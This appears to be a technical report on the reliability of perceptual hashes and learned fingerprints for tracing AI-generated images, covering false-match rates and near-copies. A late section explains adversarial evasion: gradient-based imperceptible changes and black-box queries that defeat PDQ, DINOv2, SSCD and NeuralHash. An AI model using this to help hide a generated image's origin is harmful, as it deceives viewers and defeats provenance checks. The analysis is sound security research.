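PDQ comes close to the ideal, while Blockhash, which compares the brightness of blocks of the picture, behaves as if it had only 41 bits. But the standard deviation describes typical pairs, and false matches come from the rare pairs that are much closer. The closest PDQ pair in the sample was only 10 bits apart. If the 256 bits were independent, the chance of a pair being that close would be about 10⁻⁶⁰, so a sample of 50 million pairs would almost certainly not contain one. Even if those two photographs were near-duplicates, a real registry will contain near-duplicates too.

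A calculation with invented numbers shows why such pairs matter so much. Suppose that one pair of images in a million comes from nearly the same prompt, and that 1% of those pairs match. They alone bring the average pair-level rate to one in 100 million, a thousand times the highest acceptable rate for a registry of a billion images. Even if the other pairs match with a probability of only 10⁻³⁷, the average cannot fall below one in 100 million.

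Unrelated pictures also tend to have more similar hashes when they share a visual element. McKeown and Buchanan added the same 30-pixel black border to their photographs and compared different bordered pictures. The average share of differing bits fell from 49% to 43% for pHash and from 49% to 33% for Blockhash, while PDQ's fell only from 50% to 48% and NeuralHash's barely changed. Frames, captions and logos could have the same effect in a registry of generated images.

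Removing correlations between bits, as DinoHash does, does not guarantee that the bits are independent. Suppose two bits are fair coin tosses, and a third is 1 exactly when the first two differ. No two of these bits are correlated, yet the first two determine the third. Two random hashes of this kind match with probability 1/4, compared with 1/8 for three independent bits. Features that are uncorrelated over the collection used to design the hash may also be correlated over another, such as product photographs. The binomial false-match rates for DinoHash and PDQ therefore depend on the assumption that bits are independent, and nobody has observed rates that low.

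### Why watermark keys scale better

The chance of a false match also grows with the number of registered keys if a watermark search compares the bits it reads with every key. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026) presents a watermark designed to survive when users average several marked copies, and it divides the tolerated false-match rate by the number of keys, as a fingerprint registry must.

A watermarking service, by contrast, can choose its keys at random. Whatever bits a detector reads from an unmarked picture, each then has an independent 50% chance of matching the key, so the binomial formula applies. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the number of bits matching by chance closely followed this formula for PixelSeal, a 256-bit watermark.

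A match requires 167 matching bits when checking one PixelSeal key, and only 182 when checking a billion keys with a false-match rate of 1% per query. The detector still reads about 212 bits correctly from a typical copy cropped to a quarter of its area, so such a copy would pass even in a registry of that size.

TrustMark's detector sometimes reads an identifier in an unmarked picture, but that identifier is unlikely to belong to a registered image, because there are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ possible 61-bit identifiers. If accidental readings are spread evenly over them, the chance that one matches any of a billion registered images is less than one in two billion. A growing registry therefore weakens the case for replacing watermarks with fingerprints, even where the two survive edits equally well.

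### Measuring the rate on unregistered images

The reliable way to measure a fingerprint's false-match rate is to look up pictures known to be missing from the registry and count the matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues set their thresholds this way, using edited versions of 769 photographs, and then tested them on edited versions of 745 others. The second step is needed because a threshold tuned to one set of pictures may work less well on new ones.

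Image thresholds intended to allow false matches in 1% of lookups allowed them in 0.2% to 1.3% of held-out lookups, depending on the fingerprint. The study's video thresholds, which were set with only 20 source clips, missed the same target by more, producing false matches in 3.2% to 6.8% of lookups.

The number of comparisons in a test limits how low a false-match rate it can measure. Kazempourradi and colleagues set their thresholds using 2.7 billion pairs, of which about 27 can match at a pair-level rate of 10⁻⁸, but fewer than three at 10⁻⁹. They report a target rate only if it allows at least five matches, because a stricter threshold would mostly reflect the few closest pairs that happened to be in the sample. Their test therefore cannot show whether any fingerprint reaches the 10⁻⁹ rate that a registry of ten million images needs. The pairs also provide less evidence than 2.7 billion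 independent pairs would, because the 36 versions of each photograph tend to match or fail together.

Other tests have used smaller registries. *Needle In A Haystack, Fast* (2022) searched for altered copies of the same 100 photographs in databases of 250, 2,500 and 25,000 images, so any difference in results between the databases could come only from false alarms. A service that makes ten million images a day would produce 25,000 in under four minutes.

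A company with a large registry could measure its own false-match rate much more easily than outside researchers could, because looking up one unregistered picture among a billion entries makes a billion comparisons. If the true query-level rate is 1%, then 10,000 independent pictures would produce about 100 false matches, enough to place the rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. The company would first have to check that no test picture was a copy of a registered image. The test pictures would also need to resemble those people will look up, including images that other services generated from similar prompts.

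### Why 64-bit hashes run out of thresholds

A registry can tighten a Hamming-distance threshold only in whole bits, and the strictest threshold accepts only identical hashes. If the bits of a 64-bit hash were independent coin tosses, a registry of a billion images could accept up to six differing bits and still keep the chance that a query returns a false match below 1%.

In the October 2026 benchmark, no distance threshold could keep the 64-bit versions of pHash and ISCC to a false-match rate of 10⁻⁸ per pair. That rate allows about 27 false matches among 2.7 billion pairs of different photographs, and more pairs than that had identical hashes. If the bits were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected number of identical pairs would have been 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

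A few photographs may be responsible, since a photograph that closely resembles a registered picture can produce a false match for each of its 36 versions. This makes results for short hashes unstable. pHash detected 37.3%, but the 95% interval ran from 0% to 38% because some random redraws of the test photographs left the hash with no usable threshold. Another 64-bit hash, dHash, compares neighbouring blocks of the picture. It detected 31.3% at a threshold set for a 1% query-level rate and nothing at the slightly stricter 10⁻⁷.

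These collisions undermine the shared registry that Mohit and colleagues propose, which uses 64-bit pHash and treats identical hashes as conclusive. If generated images collided as often as these product photographs, an unregistered image would share its hash with an average of more than ten entries in a registry of a billion.

A longer hash helps if its extra bits carry new information. The 256-bit version of pHash detected 49.2% of copies at 10⁻⁷, but Blockhash, which also has 256 bits, had no usable threshold at either setting. This is consistent with Blockhash's low count of equivalent independent bits on the Flickr photographs.

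### How many matches are right

The query-level rate measures how often unregistered pictures match. How likely a match is to be right also depends on how many of the pictures being looked up are registered.

Suppose a platform looks up a million uploads, of which 1% are copies of registered images. It uses DINOv2-S with a threshold set for a query-level false-match rate of 1%. At that rate, Kazempourradi and colleagues detected 62.5% of edited copies.

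| Uploads | Number | Share that match | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of registered images | 10,000 | 62.5% | 6,250 |
| All other pictures | 990,000 | 1% | 9,900 |

The platform gets 16,150 matches, of which about 39% are correct. A few of the 3,750 missed copies may also match the wrong record, which would lower that share slightly. Some of the 9,900 false matches may involve AI-generated pictures from elsewhere. Labeling those pictures "AI-generated" would be correct by luck, but the matched record would still belong to someone else.

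In general, if a share π of the pictures is registered, d is the detection rate and f is the query-level false-match rate, the share of matches that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If only one upload in a thousand is a registered copy, about 6% of matches are correct. For 99% of matches to be correct when 1% of uploads are registered copies, the false-match rate f would have to fall to about one in 16,000, even if the stricter threshold didn't cause any more registered copies to be missed. For a registry of a billion images, the Np bound guarantees that rate only if the false-match rate per pair of images is at most about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

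The 62.5% figure comes from a registry of only about 99,000 images. At the same threshold, a registry of ten million similar images would give each unregistered upload about one false match on average. If those false matches were independent, only about 1% of all matches would be correct.

Matches are much more likely to be correct when people look up only pictures they find suspicious. If half of the pictures submitted to a checking tool are registered, about 98% of its matches are correct under the original figures of 62.5% and 1%. The same fingerprint and threshold can therefore be good enough for such a tool but far too unreliable for automatically labelling everything uploaded to a platform.

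## Measured false-match rates and the problem of near-copies

Published false-match rates for perceptual hashes range from about one in a trillion to 78%, in large part because they measure different things. Some are wrong matches per pair of images, some are wrong matches per image looked up, and others are the share of images in a collection that match another image in it. The rates also depend on the match threshold and on what the pictures show, and developers have not always disclosed either.

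### Apple's and Microsoft's figures

Apple published false-match figures for NeuralHash in August 2021, when it planned to use the hash to find known images of child sexual abuse in customers' online photo libraries. Apple (2021) compared 100 million other photographs with hashes from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and found three false matches. It found none among about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography, but that sample was too small to show much about the false-match rate for such pictures. If the rate were six in a million, a sample of this size would still contain no false matches about one time in twenty.

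The rate of three in 100 million is per image looked up, so converting it to a rate per pair requires the number of hashes in the database. Brad Dwyer, a founder of the computer-vision company Roboflow, wrote in the company's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) that he had looked for that number and could not find it. *ftpsi parameters*, a critique from the privacy research group Open Privacy, adds that outsiders know nothing about the photographs in Apple's main test. This matters because a hash designed for general use may still work worse on some kinds of picture.

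Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion, mostly because it would act only after about 30 matches. It chose that threshold by assuming that one photograph in a million would match falsely, 33 times the rate it had measured. At the assumed rate, and if false matches are independent, an account would need nearly six million photographs before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion. A registry of generated images cannot rely on such a threshold, because someone tracing a single picture has only one match to go on.

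The usual figure for PhotoDNA's false-match rate is one in 50 billion. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure from a 2023 European Commission report back to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who developed the hash with Microsoft. They found no explanation there of how he arrived at it. They also quote requirements that Microsoft, Farid and the National Center drew up in 2008, a year before PhotoDNA appeared. One was to misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion, so the figure may have begun as a design target.

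### Independent tests of NeuralHash and PhotoDNA

Dwyer computed NeuralHashes for the 1.43 million pictures in ImageNet, a public collection for training image classifiers, and searched for identical hashes. After he set aside 8,272 exact duplicate files, 595 collisions remained. Nearly all were between a picture and a resized, recompressed or watermarked copy of it, which is what the hash is supposed to find. Only two pairs showed different things: a nail and a ski, and a hatchet and a nematode worm. That is a rate of two in a trillion pairs. Roboflow gives it as two in two trillion, which counts every pair twice.

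Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, cryptographers at KU Leuven, hashed 202,599 celebrity portraits and an equally large set of pictures without people, then inspected the collisions by eye. When they could not tell whether two pictures were copies, they did not count the pair as a false match. Neither NeuralHash nor PhotoDNA produced a false match among the pictures without people. Among the portraits, the researchers found 12 sets of visibly different portraits that shared a NeuralHash value, and 270 such sets after they blurred the portraits heavily. Apple reproduced these results.

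PhotoDNA hashes are 1,152 bits long, so even slightly altered copies of an image rarely have identical hashes, and matching them requires a distance threshold. Software treats each hash as a list of numbers and calculates the Euclidean distance between two lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Microsoft has not disclosed its threshold. An earlier analysis recommended a value between 150 and 175 and reported no false matches below 200, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one false match at a distance of 144, and 32 at distances up to 175.

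The table gives these counts as rates per pair. The "equivalent bits" are the number of fair, independent bits that would all agree by chance at the measured rate.

| Hash and match rule | Pictures | Pairs compared | False matches | Rate per pair | Equivalent bits | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical | ImageNet | 1.0 trillion | 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 39 | Roboflow |
| NeuralHash, identical | no people | 20.5 billion | 0 | below about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | – | Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel |
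| NeuralHash, identical | portraits | 20.5 billion | 12 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 31 | Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel |
| NeuralHash, identical | heavily blurred portraits | 20.5 billion | 270 or more | over 10⁻⁸ | 26 | Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel |
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 150 | portraits | 20.5 billion | 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 34 | Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel |
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 175 | portraits | 20.5 billion | 32 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 29 | Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel |

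Portraits collided about 300 times as often as ImageNet pictures under the same hash and rule. The two results for ordinary pictures are consistent, since at the ImageNet rate a set of 202,599 pictures would contain 0.04 collisions on average.

Most of the portraits are similarly framed, with the subject facing the camera, so many hash bits tend to have the same value across portraits. Each of NeuralHash's 96 bits was a 1 in 35% to 65% of the pictures without people, while 30 bits fell outside that range for the portraits. The researchers calculated that this bias alone would lead to the first collision after about 12 trillion images, but it came after about 70,000.

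Dependence between the bits probably explains most of the remaining gap. If two bits are independent and each is 1 half the time, they agree in half of all images. Almost every pair of bits agreed in 40% to 60% of the pictures without people, but 14% of pairs fell outside that range for portraits. The distances that McKeown and Buchanan measured between typical Flickr photographs had implied that NeuralHash behaves like a hash with 69 independent bits. Actual collisions imply only 39 for ImageNet and 31 for portraits, so an estimate based on typical pairs of images can be far too high.

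### Does the PhotoDNA claim fail?

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA misses its one-in-50-billion requirement by many orders of magnitude. That conclusion depends on what the one-in-50-billion figure counts. The "false positive rates" they report, 0.001% at a threshold of 150 and 0.03% at 175, are the shares of portraits that matched at least one of the other 200,000. The shares grow with the size of the collection, and they estimate 0.5% and 16% for 100 million portraits. They estimate 78% for NeuralHash with 100 million heavily blurred portraits.

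If one in 50 billion is a rate per pair, the expected number of false matches among 20.5 billion pairs is 0.4. The one match found at a threshold of 150 would be consistent with that rate, but the 32 found at 175 would not. But the 2008 requirement is worded in terms of misclassifying an image, which suggests a rate per image looked up. If so, the claim is wrong at both thresholds, at least for portraits. With a database of one million portraits, the rate measured at 150 implies a false match in about one of every 20,000 lookups.

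That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single collision. The true rate could plausibly be more than five times higher or about forty times lower. Portraits are also a hard case, and the researchers did not have access to the illegal images that PhotoDNA is designed to find.

Their figures for missed copies need caution for a different reason, because they counted two photographs of a celebrity in nearly the same pose as images that should match. By that standard, they identified at least 4,629 portraits that should match another one. NeuralHash missed about two thirds of these when it required identical hashes, and PhotoDNA missed 24% at a threshold of 150 and 18% at 175. But a service that traces pictures to individual records would want to tell such photographs apart, because each has its own record.

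### PDQ and learned descriptors

PDQ has produced few false matches on photographs at its usual threshold of 30 bits. McKeown and Buchanan compared different Flickr photographs after compressing, shrinking, cropping, mirroring or adding a border or visible watermark to them. The closest two were 52 bits apart. One pair in their unedited sample was only 10 bits apart, but the later result fits the suspicion that those two photographs were near-duplicates. NeuralHash did worse after the same edits, and at least one pair of different photographs with borders had identical hashes.

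Loosening the threshold to catch more edited copies can also produce more false matches. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022), a study of how software that searches people's phones for forbidden images could be used for surveillance, found that 1% of innocent images matched at a threshold of about 83 bits for PDQ and 9 bits for NeuralHash.

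False matches rise steeply as the limit increases from 70 to 90 bits. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* gives rough estimates for checking the 4.5 billion images then shared on WhatsApp each day against a database of 100,000 hashes. With PDQ, a limit of 70 bits would wrongly flag about a million images a day, 85 bits about 130 million, and 90 bits about 1.6 billion. Even 70 bits implies a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per pair, more than ten thousand times the rate expected if each bit were an independent coin toss.

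The October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues is the most useful source for learned descriptors because it applied the same procedure to all of them. The researchers set thresholds meant to allow a false match in 1% of lookups. On held-out photographs, the measured rates were 1.1% for DINOv2-S, 1.0% for SSCD and PDQ, and 0.8% for the ISC21 winner. Rates ranged from 0.2% to 1.3% across the 17 fingerprints with a usable threshold. The other four, including aHash and Blockhash, matched nothing.

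Making the thresholds ten times stricter reduced detection by only a few points for SSCD and DINOv2-S, but the benchmark could not test the false-match rate of one in a billion pairs that a registry of ten million images would need.

Kazempourradi and colleagues looked up other photographs of registered products to test whether networks confuse different photographs of the same object. At the 1% threshold, SSCD had the highest error rate, 0.7%. CLIP's was 0.2% and DINOv2-S's rounded to zero, though general networks like these might be expected to make this mistake. CLIP's rate was low only because its threshold was so strict that it also missed most edited copies.

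### When near-copies count as different images

Kazempourradi and colleagues removed apparent copies from the registry before running any of these benchmarks. Product catalogues reuse designs, so the same artwork may appear on cases for several phone models, and the same ring may appear with different stones. The researchers treated two photographs as copies if any of three fingerprints (PDQ, SSCD or DINOv2-B) placed them very close together. They dropped 6,015 photographs from the registry and 486 of the 2,000 unregistered photographs intended for measuring false matches. Nearly a quarter of those test photographs therefore had an apparent copy elsewhere in the data.

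They then repeated the measurement with a weaker clean-up, which required two of the three fingerprints to agree, and with no clean-up. The table gives the share of edited copies detected at a false-match rate of one in ten million pairs.

| Fingerprint | One fingerprint enough | Two must agree | No clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 75.5% | 66.5% | 21.2% |
| SSCD | 71.2% | 51.2% | 21.7% |
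| DINOv2-B | 65.0% | 53.7% | 19.9% |
| DINOv2-S | 61.2% | 54.4% | 19.2% |
| PDQ | 49.5% | 47.1% | 21.4% |
| pHash, 256 bits | 49.2% | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP | 35.6% | 34.4% | 17.0% |

Without the clean-up, every fingerprint detected less than 24% of copies, whether the researchers set its threshold by the rate of false matches per pair or allowed false matches in 1% of lookups. The clean-up had the largest effect in the fingerprint study, far larger than the difference between a good fingerprint and a mediocre one.

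The drop follows from how the researchers set the threshold. If a quarter of unregistered pictures have a near-copy in the registry, keeping false matches to about 1% of lookups means rejecting nearly all of those near-copies. The threshold must therefore be smaller than the distance between two versions of one design. An edited copy matches only if the edit changed its fingerprint by less than this threshold. On average, about 21% of queries did, or fewer than eight of the 36 versions of each picture.

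The clean-up also changed the ranking of the methods. SSCD lost 20 percentage points when the rule required two fingerprints to agree, and it fell behind both versions of DINOv2. The original rule had favored the three fingerprints it used, SSCD, DINOv2-B and PDQ, because it removed every pair that any one of them placed very close together, including some of that fingerprint's most likely errors. The ISC21 winner was not used in the rule and kept its lead, so its result is more trustworthy than that of SSCD, the other copy detector.

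Near-copies affected ranking much less. The share of searches that ranked the true original first changed by at most a few percentage points, because an edited copy is usually still closer to its own original than to a variant. Near-copies therefore do less harm when a person checks a shortlist of candidates than when the system accepts matches automatically. They still cause problems when the picture is not registered, because the closest entry is then a near-copy that looks convincing.

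Kazempourradi and colleagues also examined 54 photographs that their rule marked as recoloured or remounted versions of a registered one. In 216 lookups based on these, SSCD matched the registered picture 139 times, DINOv2-S 96 times, PDQ 31 times and pHash 3 times. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SSCD, because a photograph could enter the group by being close to a registered one under SSCD. Still, the hashes seem to distinguish such variants from the registered picture better than learned descriptors do, though they also miss more genuine copies.

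Whether these matches are errors depends on what the registry is for. Kazempourradi and colleagues distinguish between two questions, whether two images show the same artwork and whether an image is the one for which someone signed a particular manifest. A match to a recoloured variant is correct for the first question but an error for the second. They suggest that a registry meant to identify artworks should group all variants under one entry.

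### Checking local details

Adobe's system suggests a possible remedy, finding a candidate by its fingerprint and then comparing the two pictures closely. Kazempourradi and colleagues tried this with two standard algorithms, SIFT and RANSAC. SIFT finds distinctive points in each picture, such as corners, and describes the small patch around each one. RANSAC then looks for a single geometric transformation, such as a shift combined with a rotation, that maps as many points as possible in one picture onto matching points in the other. The points that fit are called inliers. A copy should share many inliers with its original and few with an unrelated picture.

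The researchers hoped this check would add precision that a fingerprint lacks. The table shows their results for DINOv2-S on the cleaned registry, including the number of false matches in 26,820 lookups using unregistered photographs.

| Fingerprint threshold | Inliers required | Copies detected | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict | no check | 61.2% | 180 |
| slightly looser | 9 | 60.9% | 124 |
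| slightly looser | 12 | 60.4% | 104 |
| slightly looser | 278 | 20.6% | 0 |
| much looser | 12 | 79.3% | 4,390 |
| much looser | 266 | 26.8% | 146 |

A much looser threshold with a modest check found 79% of the copies but produced a false match in 16% of the lookups that should have found nothing. False matches returned to roughly their original level only when a match required at least 266 inliers. Few edited copies share that many points with their original, so detection fell to 27%.

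The check failed to raise detection because most of the remaining false matches were again near-copies. Two phone cases with the same artwork have the same corners in the same places, and changing the artwork's colour does not necessarily move them. The comparison correctly identifies the shared content, but that is not enough to determine which record the query came from.

Requiring 12 inliers still removed about four in ten false matches and lowered detection by less than one percentage point. With PDQ, it halved false matches, from 267 to 134, and lowered detection by 1.4 points. That trade-off is worthwhile when a match could lead to an accusation, though the service has to store the original pictures. Expected false matches rise in proportion to the number of registry entries, so doubling the registry would cancel the gain.

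This experiment does not test Adobe's method directly. Adobe uses a neural network for its second stage and also trains its fingerprint to separate pictures with editorial changes. Such a system might reject a recoloured variant that passes a check on local points, but it would then also tend to reject a recoloured copy of the registered picture.

Comparing the two pictures cannot fully resolve this conflict. Suppose one designer registers a blue version of a pattern and another separately registers a red one. If somebody recolours the blue version red, the result may be identical to the second designer's picture. Which record is correct depends on the file's history, but a fingerprint records only its appearance. Individual watermark keys avoid the problem while they remain readable, because the two designers' files would have carried different keys from the start.

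### Near-copies among generated images

Roboflow, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, and Kazempourradi and colleagues all counted false matches in collections of photographs, not in a registry of generated images. Their results show what could go wrong in such a registry, but they do not provide a rate its operator could use.

A generator's registry can fill with near-copies in several ways. The generator may return a batch of pictures for one request, and users often change a word in the prompt and try again, or ask for a correction to one corner of a picture they like. Different users may also copy the same prompt from a public gallery. If they use the same model, settings and starting noise, they can get practically the same picture.

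Near-copies from a single user are easier to handle. If a search returns the wrong image out of four made from one request, the record still has the correct model, account and prompt. The service can group the four under one entry, as Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend for catalogue designs, and lose very little information.

Grouping does not solve the problem when the near-copies belong to different users. The group can still support the conclusion that an image came from this service, but it contains several accounts, and only one of them produced the image being traced. A popular prompt could easily produce more near-copies than the ten candidates that C2PA's lookup interface returns by default, so the account that made the image might be missing from the list.

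This problem may be worse with some fingerprints than with others. The replicas that Wang and colleagues studied had far lower similarity scores under SSCD than under DINOv2, so a copy detector like SSCD may be better at distinguishing two users' results. That would be another reason for a company to train its own detector.

The results for portraits suggest that a registry can produce many false matches even without near-copies if many of its pictures follow the same conventions. At the rate measured on ImageNet, a registry of a billion images that accepted only identical NeuralHashes would produce about one false match in 500 lookups. At the rate for celebrity portraits, the same registry filled with portraits would produce more than one false match for every two lookups. Generated portraits are often just as frontal and centred as those of celebrities, but that alone does not establish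 that they would collide as often.

A company that runs a generator could measure its false-match rate by registering every image except those from a random sample of accounts, then looking up the unregistered ones. Any match would lead to another person's record. The company would have to exclude requests in which the user had uploaded an existing picture, since the output might be a genuine copy of a registered one. Because its logs show which account made each image, the company would not need to use the fingerprints it is testing to decide which pictures are near-copies. Outside researchers could try something similar on a smaller scale with DiffusionDB, a public collection of generated images and their prompts.

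Editing tools create another kind of near-copy, which can cause a real photograph to be labelled AI-generated. Suppose someone uploads a holiday photograph to a generator and asks it to remove a passer-by. The service registers the result, which differs from the photograph in perhaps 1% of its area. In the benchmark's test of partial edits, SSCD matched 99% of pairs that differed by that much. If the photographer later posts the untouched original, a lookup will probably match it to the edited version and label it AI-generated. This error occurs without any attack on the system, and a stricter threshold would prevent it only if it also rejected lightly edited copies of generated images. A watermark would not cause this error, because the generator would have marked only the edited version.

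## Deliberate evasion of a hash

The false matches and missed copies so far were unintentional, but someone who wants to hide where a generated picture came from can choose the edit. A crude edit is often enough. Cropping a picture to 70% of its width and height defeats PDQ, and leaving it inside a larger screenshot defeats nearly every fingerprint. Viewers can see those changes, and a service can prepare for some of them. An attacker can also compute a change for one particular picture that is too faint to see, which is harder to defend against.

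### Why a fingerprint can survive noise but not a chosen change

Suppose one feature of a learned descriptor is a weighted sum of the picture's pixel values, which is a fair approximation for very small changes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 such values. If all the weights have the same size w, and noise moves each value up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel. The feature then typically changes by

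ε · w · √n

If every value instead moves in the direction that raises the feature, nothing cancels and the change is ε · w · n, which is √n, or about 388, times as large. By this estimate, a chosen change of 2 levels on the 0 to 255 scale affects the feature as much as random noise of 776 levels, about three times the range from black to white.

The real advantage is smaller, because the weights are unequal and an attacker has to move many features at once. But the estimate shows how a fingerprint can tolerate heavy noise and still fail after a change nobody can see. An attacker who has the network can find such a change without much difficulty. The network's output varies smoothly with the pixels, so the attacker can use calculus to work out how to adjust each pixel to lower the similarity fastest. Developers can't simply remove this smoothness, because it also helps the fingerprint survive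 compression.

To evade a hash, an attacker only has to change enough bits to pass the match threshold. With a 96-bit hash and a limit of 16 differing bits, 17 flips are enough. Singhi and colleagues argue that hashes are harder to attack than classifiers because fooling a classifier takes a change to one output, while fooling a 1,000-bit hash takes changes to at least 500 bits. This overstates the difficulty, because 500 flips would make the copy's hash as different from the original's as an unrelated picture's, and the copy stops matching well before that. They did find that attacks succeeded less often on longer hashes.

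The threshold links evasion to false matches. The strict threshold that a large registry needs also leaves the attacker fewer bits to flip.

### The October 2026 attacks

Kazempourradi and colleagues attacked the fingerprints in their benchmark using 100 registered product photographs for each setting. In the white-box tests, the attacker had access to the fingerprinting method. They let each pixel value change by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels out of 255. They counted an evasion when the saved picture's similarity score fell below the threshold for one false match in ten million pairs.

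With changes capped at 2 levels, the attack evaded DINOv2-S, SSCD, the ISC21 winner and CLIP on all 100 photographs. The altered pictures had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 47.3 decibels, so the attack changed them less than a TrustMark watermark would. Although the sample is small, 100 successes out of 100 make a true success rate below about 96% unlikely for pictures of this kind.

The older hashes were somewhat harder to evade. Their bits jump between 0 and 1, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. The researchers therefore attacked smooth approximations of the hashes, then checked the results on the real ones. At 2 levels, they evaded PDQ on 22% of the photographs, pHash on 74% and ISCC on 81%. For PDQ, the rate rose to 56% at 4 levels and 97% at 8.

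PDQ's design explains some of its resistance. If no brightness value on its 64 by 64 grid changes by more than ε levels, the square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most 64ε. With the usual scaling, the cosine transform preserves this total. At PDQ's usual limit of 30 bits, the attacker has to share it among at least 32 coefficients, since the distances are nearly always even. If the median is close to zero, the wave patterns behind those coefficients can have a typical strength of at most

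2ε / √32 ≈ 0.35ε

With a cap of 2 levels, evasion therefore succeeds only if 32 of PDQ's patterns in the picture are weaker than about 0.7 of a level. With a cap of 8, that limit rises to 2.8 levels. The number of patterns that weak varies from picture to picture, so the rates for product photographs may not hold for generated images.

The researchers also tested transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares the change on other models and hopes it works on the target. They used DINOv2-S, SSCD and CLIP together, capped the change at 8 levels and set a slightly looser match threshold. The altered photographs evaded SSCD and every version of DINOv2. Of these photographs, 10% evaded the ISC21 winner, and none evaded PDQ or the 256-bit pHash.

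SSCD and DINOv2-S were among the models used to prepare the attack, so its success against them does not show that it transfers to unfamiliar models. The ISC21 winner better represents a copy detector that the attacker has never seen. Its measured rate of 10% comes from 100 photographs, so the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 18%. ISCC did badly because faint changes disrupt its border trimming, as watermarks also do. About half of the photographs evaded it even with a cap of 2 levels.

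Kazempourradi and colleagues describe their attacks as simple, so a more skilled attacker might exceed 22% against PDQ.

### Why earlier studies disagree

Researchers had published attacks on perceptual hashes before Apple announced NeuralHash. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted the NeuralHash network from a Mac, attacked it with 10,000 ImageNet photographs and changed the hash of every one. For their main result, they counted a single flipped bit as a success, which suits a system that requires identical hashes but is too lenient for one that tolerates some difference. They also flipped more than half of the hash bits for every photograph they tried, and the pictures still looked much the same, with an average structural similarity (SSIM) of about 0.96, where identical pictures score 1.

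In two other studies, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2022) and Prokos and colleagues (2023) evaded PDQ and PhotoDNA with black-box attacks, in which the attacker can submit pictures and see their hashes but doesn't have the hashing algorithm. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, objected that such attacks will always succeed if the attacker may distort the picture enough and make enough queries. They allowed at most 5,000 queries for each of 100 ImageNet photographs and judged the hashes much more favourably.

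| Study | Hash | What the attacker had | Bits that had to change | Share evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | NeuralHash | the network | over 50% | 100% |
| Madden and colleagues | NeuralHash | up to 5,000 queries | over 30% | at most 28% |
| Madden and colleagues | PhotoDNA | up to 5,000 queries | over 30% | at most 92% |
| Madden and colleagues | PDQ | up to 5,000 queries | over 30% | at most 1% |
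| Jain and colleagues, as cited by Madden and colleagues | PDQ | up to 8 million queries | over 30% | 73% |
| Kazempourradi and colleagues | PDQ | the method | enough to fail the benchmark's threshold | 22% to 97% |

The gap between 100% and 28% for NeuralHash comes from how much the attacker knows. Struppek and colleagues met the harder condition, since they flipped more of the bits.

The match threshold also affects the results for PDQ. Madden and colleagues required an attack to change more than 30% of the hash, or at least 77 of PDQ's 256 bits, because most pairs of different pictures are at least that far apart. A registry with the usual limit stops matching at 31 bits, so many of the pictures they counted as failed attacks might have escaped a real registry. But they also allowed far more damage to the picture than the October 2026 tests did, typically a change of roughly 25 levels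 by their measure, and PDQ still resisted the attacks. An attacker limited to a few thousand queries seems to have little success against PDQ.

PDQ's code is public, so an attacker can compute as many hashes as they like at home without querying anyone's system. Madden and colleagues justify the black-box setting on the grounds that companies keep their hashing methods secret. Microsoft does share PhotoDNA only under non-disclosure agreements, but this secrecy did little to protect it in Madden and colleagues' own test. Anyone can download PDQ, DINOv2 and SSCD, so for these three the white-box results are the relevant ones.

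A public method also lets attackers check whether an altered picture still matches its original before they post it, and try again if it does. The registry's operator sees only a lookup that finds no match, as it would for a real photograph.

### Training a hash against attacks

DinoHash was the main attempt to build a hash for generated images that resists such changes. Its developers used adversarial training, in which the training program attacks each picture and then adjusts the network so that the attack no longer works. Singhi and colleagues first asked only that the attacked picture and the clean one get the same hash. The network met that goal by giving every image the same hash. They then kept a copy of the original network, H₀, and trained the new one, H, to minimise

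Σᵢ max ‖H(x′ᵢ) − H₀(xᵢ)‖₁

where xᵢ is a clean picture and the maximum is over all versions x′ᵢ in which no pixel value has moved by more than 8 levels. Because the target is the old network's hash of the clean picture, different pictures keep different hashes. The training images came from DiffusionDB, so they were AI-generated.

Singhi and colleagues report that DinoHash scored 62.0% under white-box attack at 4 levels and 64.8% at 8, while NeuralHash and the Stable Signature watermark scored 0.1% or less. They do not define the score, so this apparently large gain is hard to interpret. If the score is the share of pictures that still matched, an attacker could hide more than a third of them. If it is the share of bits that stayed the same, the average attacked copy differed from its original in about 36 of 96 bits, and nearly all copies would fail to match.

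The two scores are also in the wrong order, with DinoHash appearing more robust at 8 levels than at 4. Every change allowed at 4 levels is also allowed at 8, so the best possible attack must do at least as well at 8. The attack in this test therefore missed changes that would have worked, and DinoHash's true robustness at 8 levels is lower than 64.8%.

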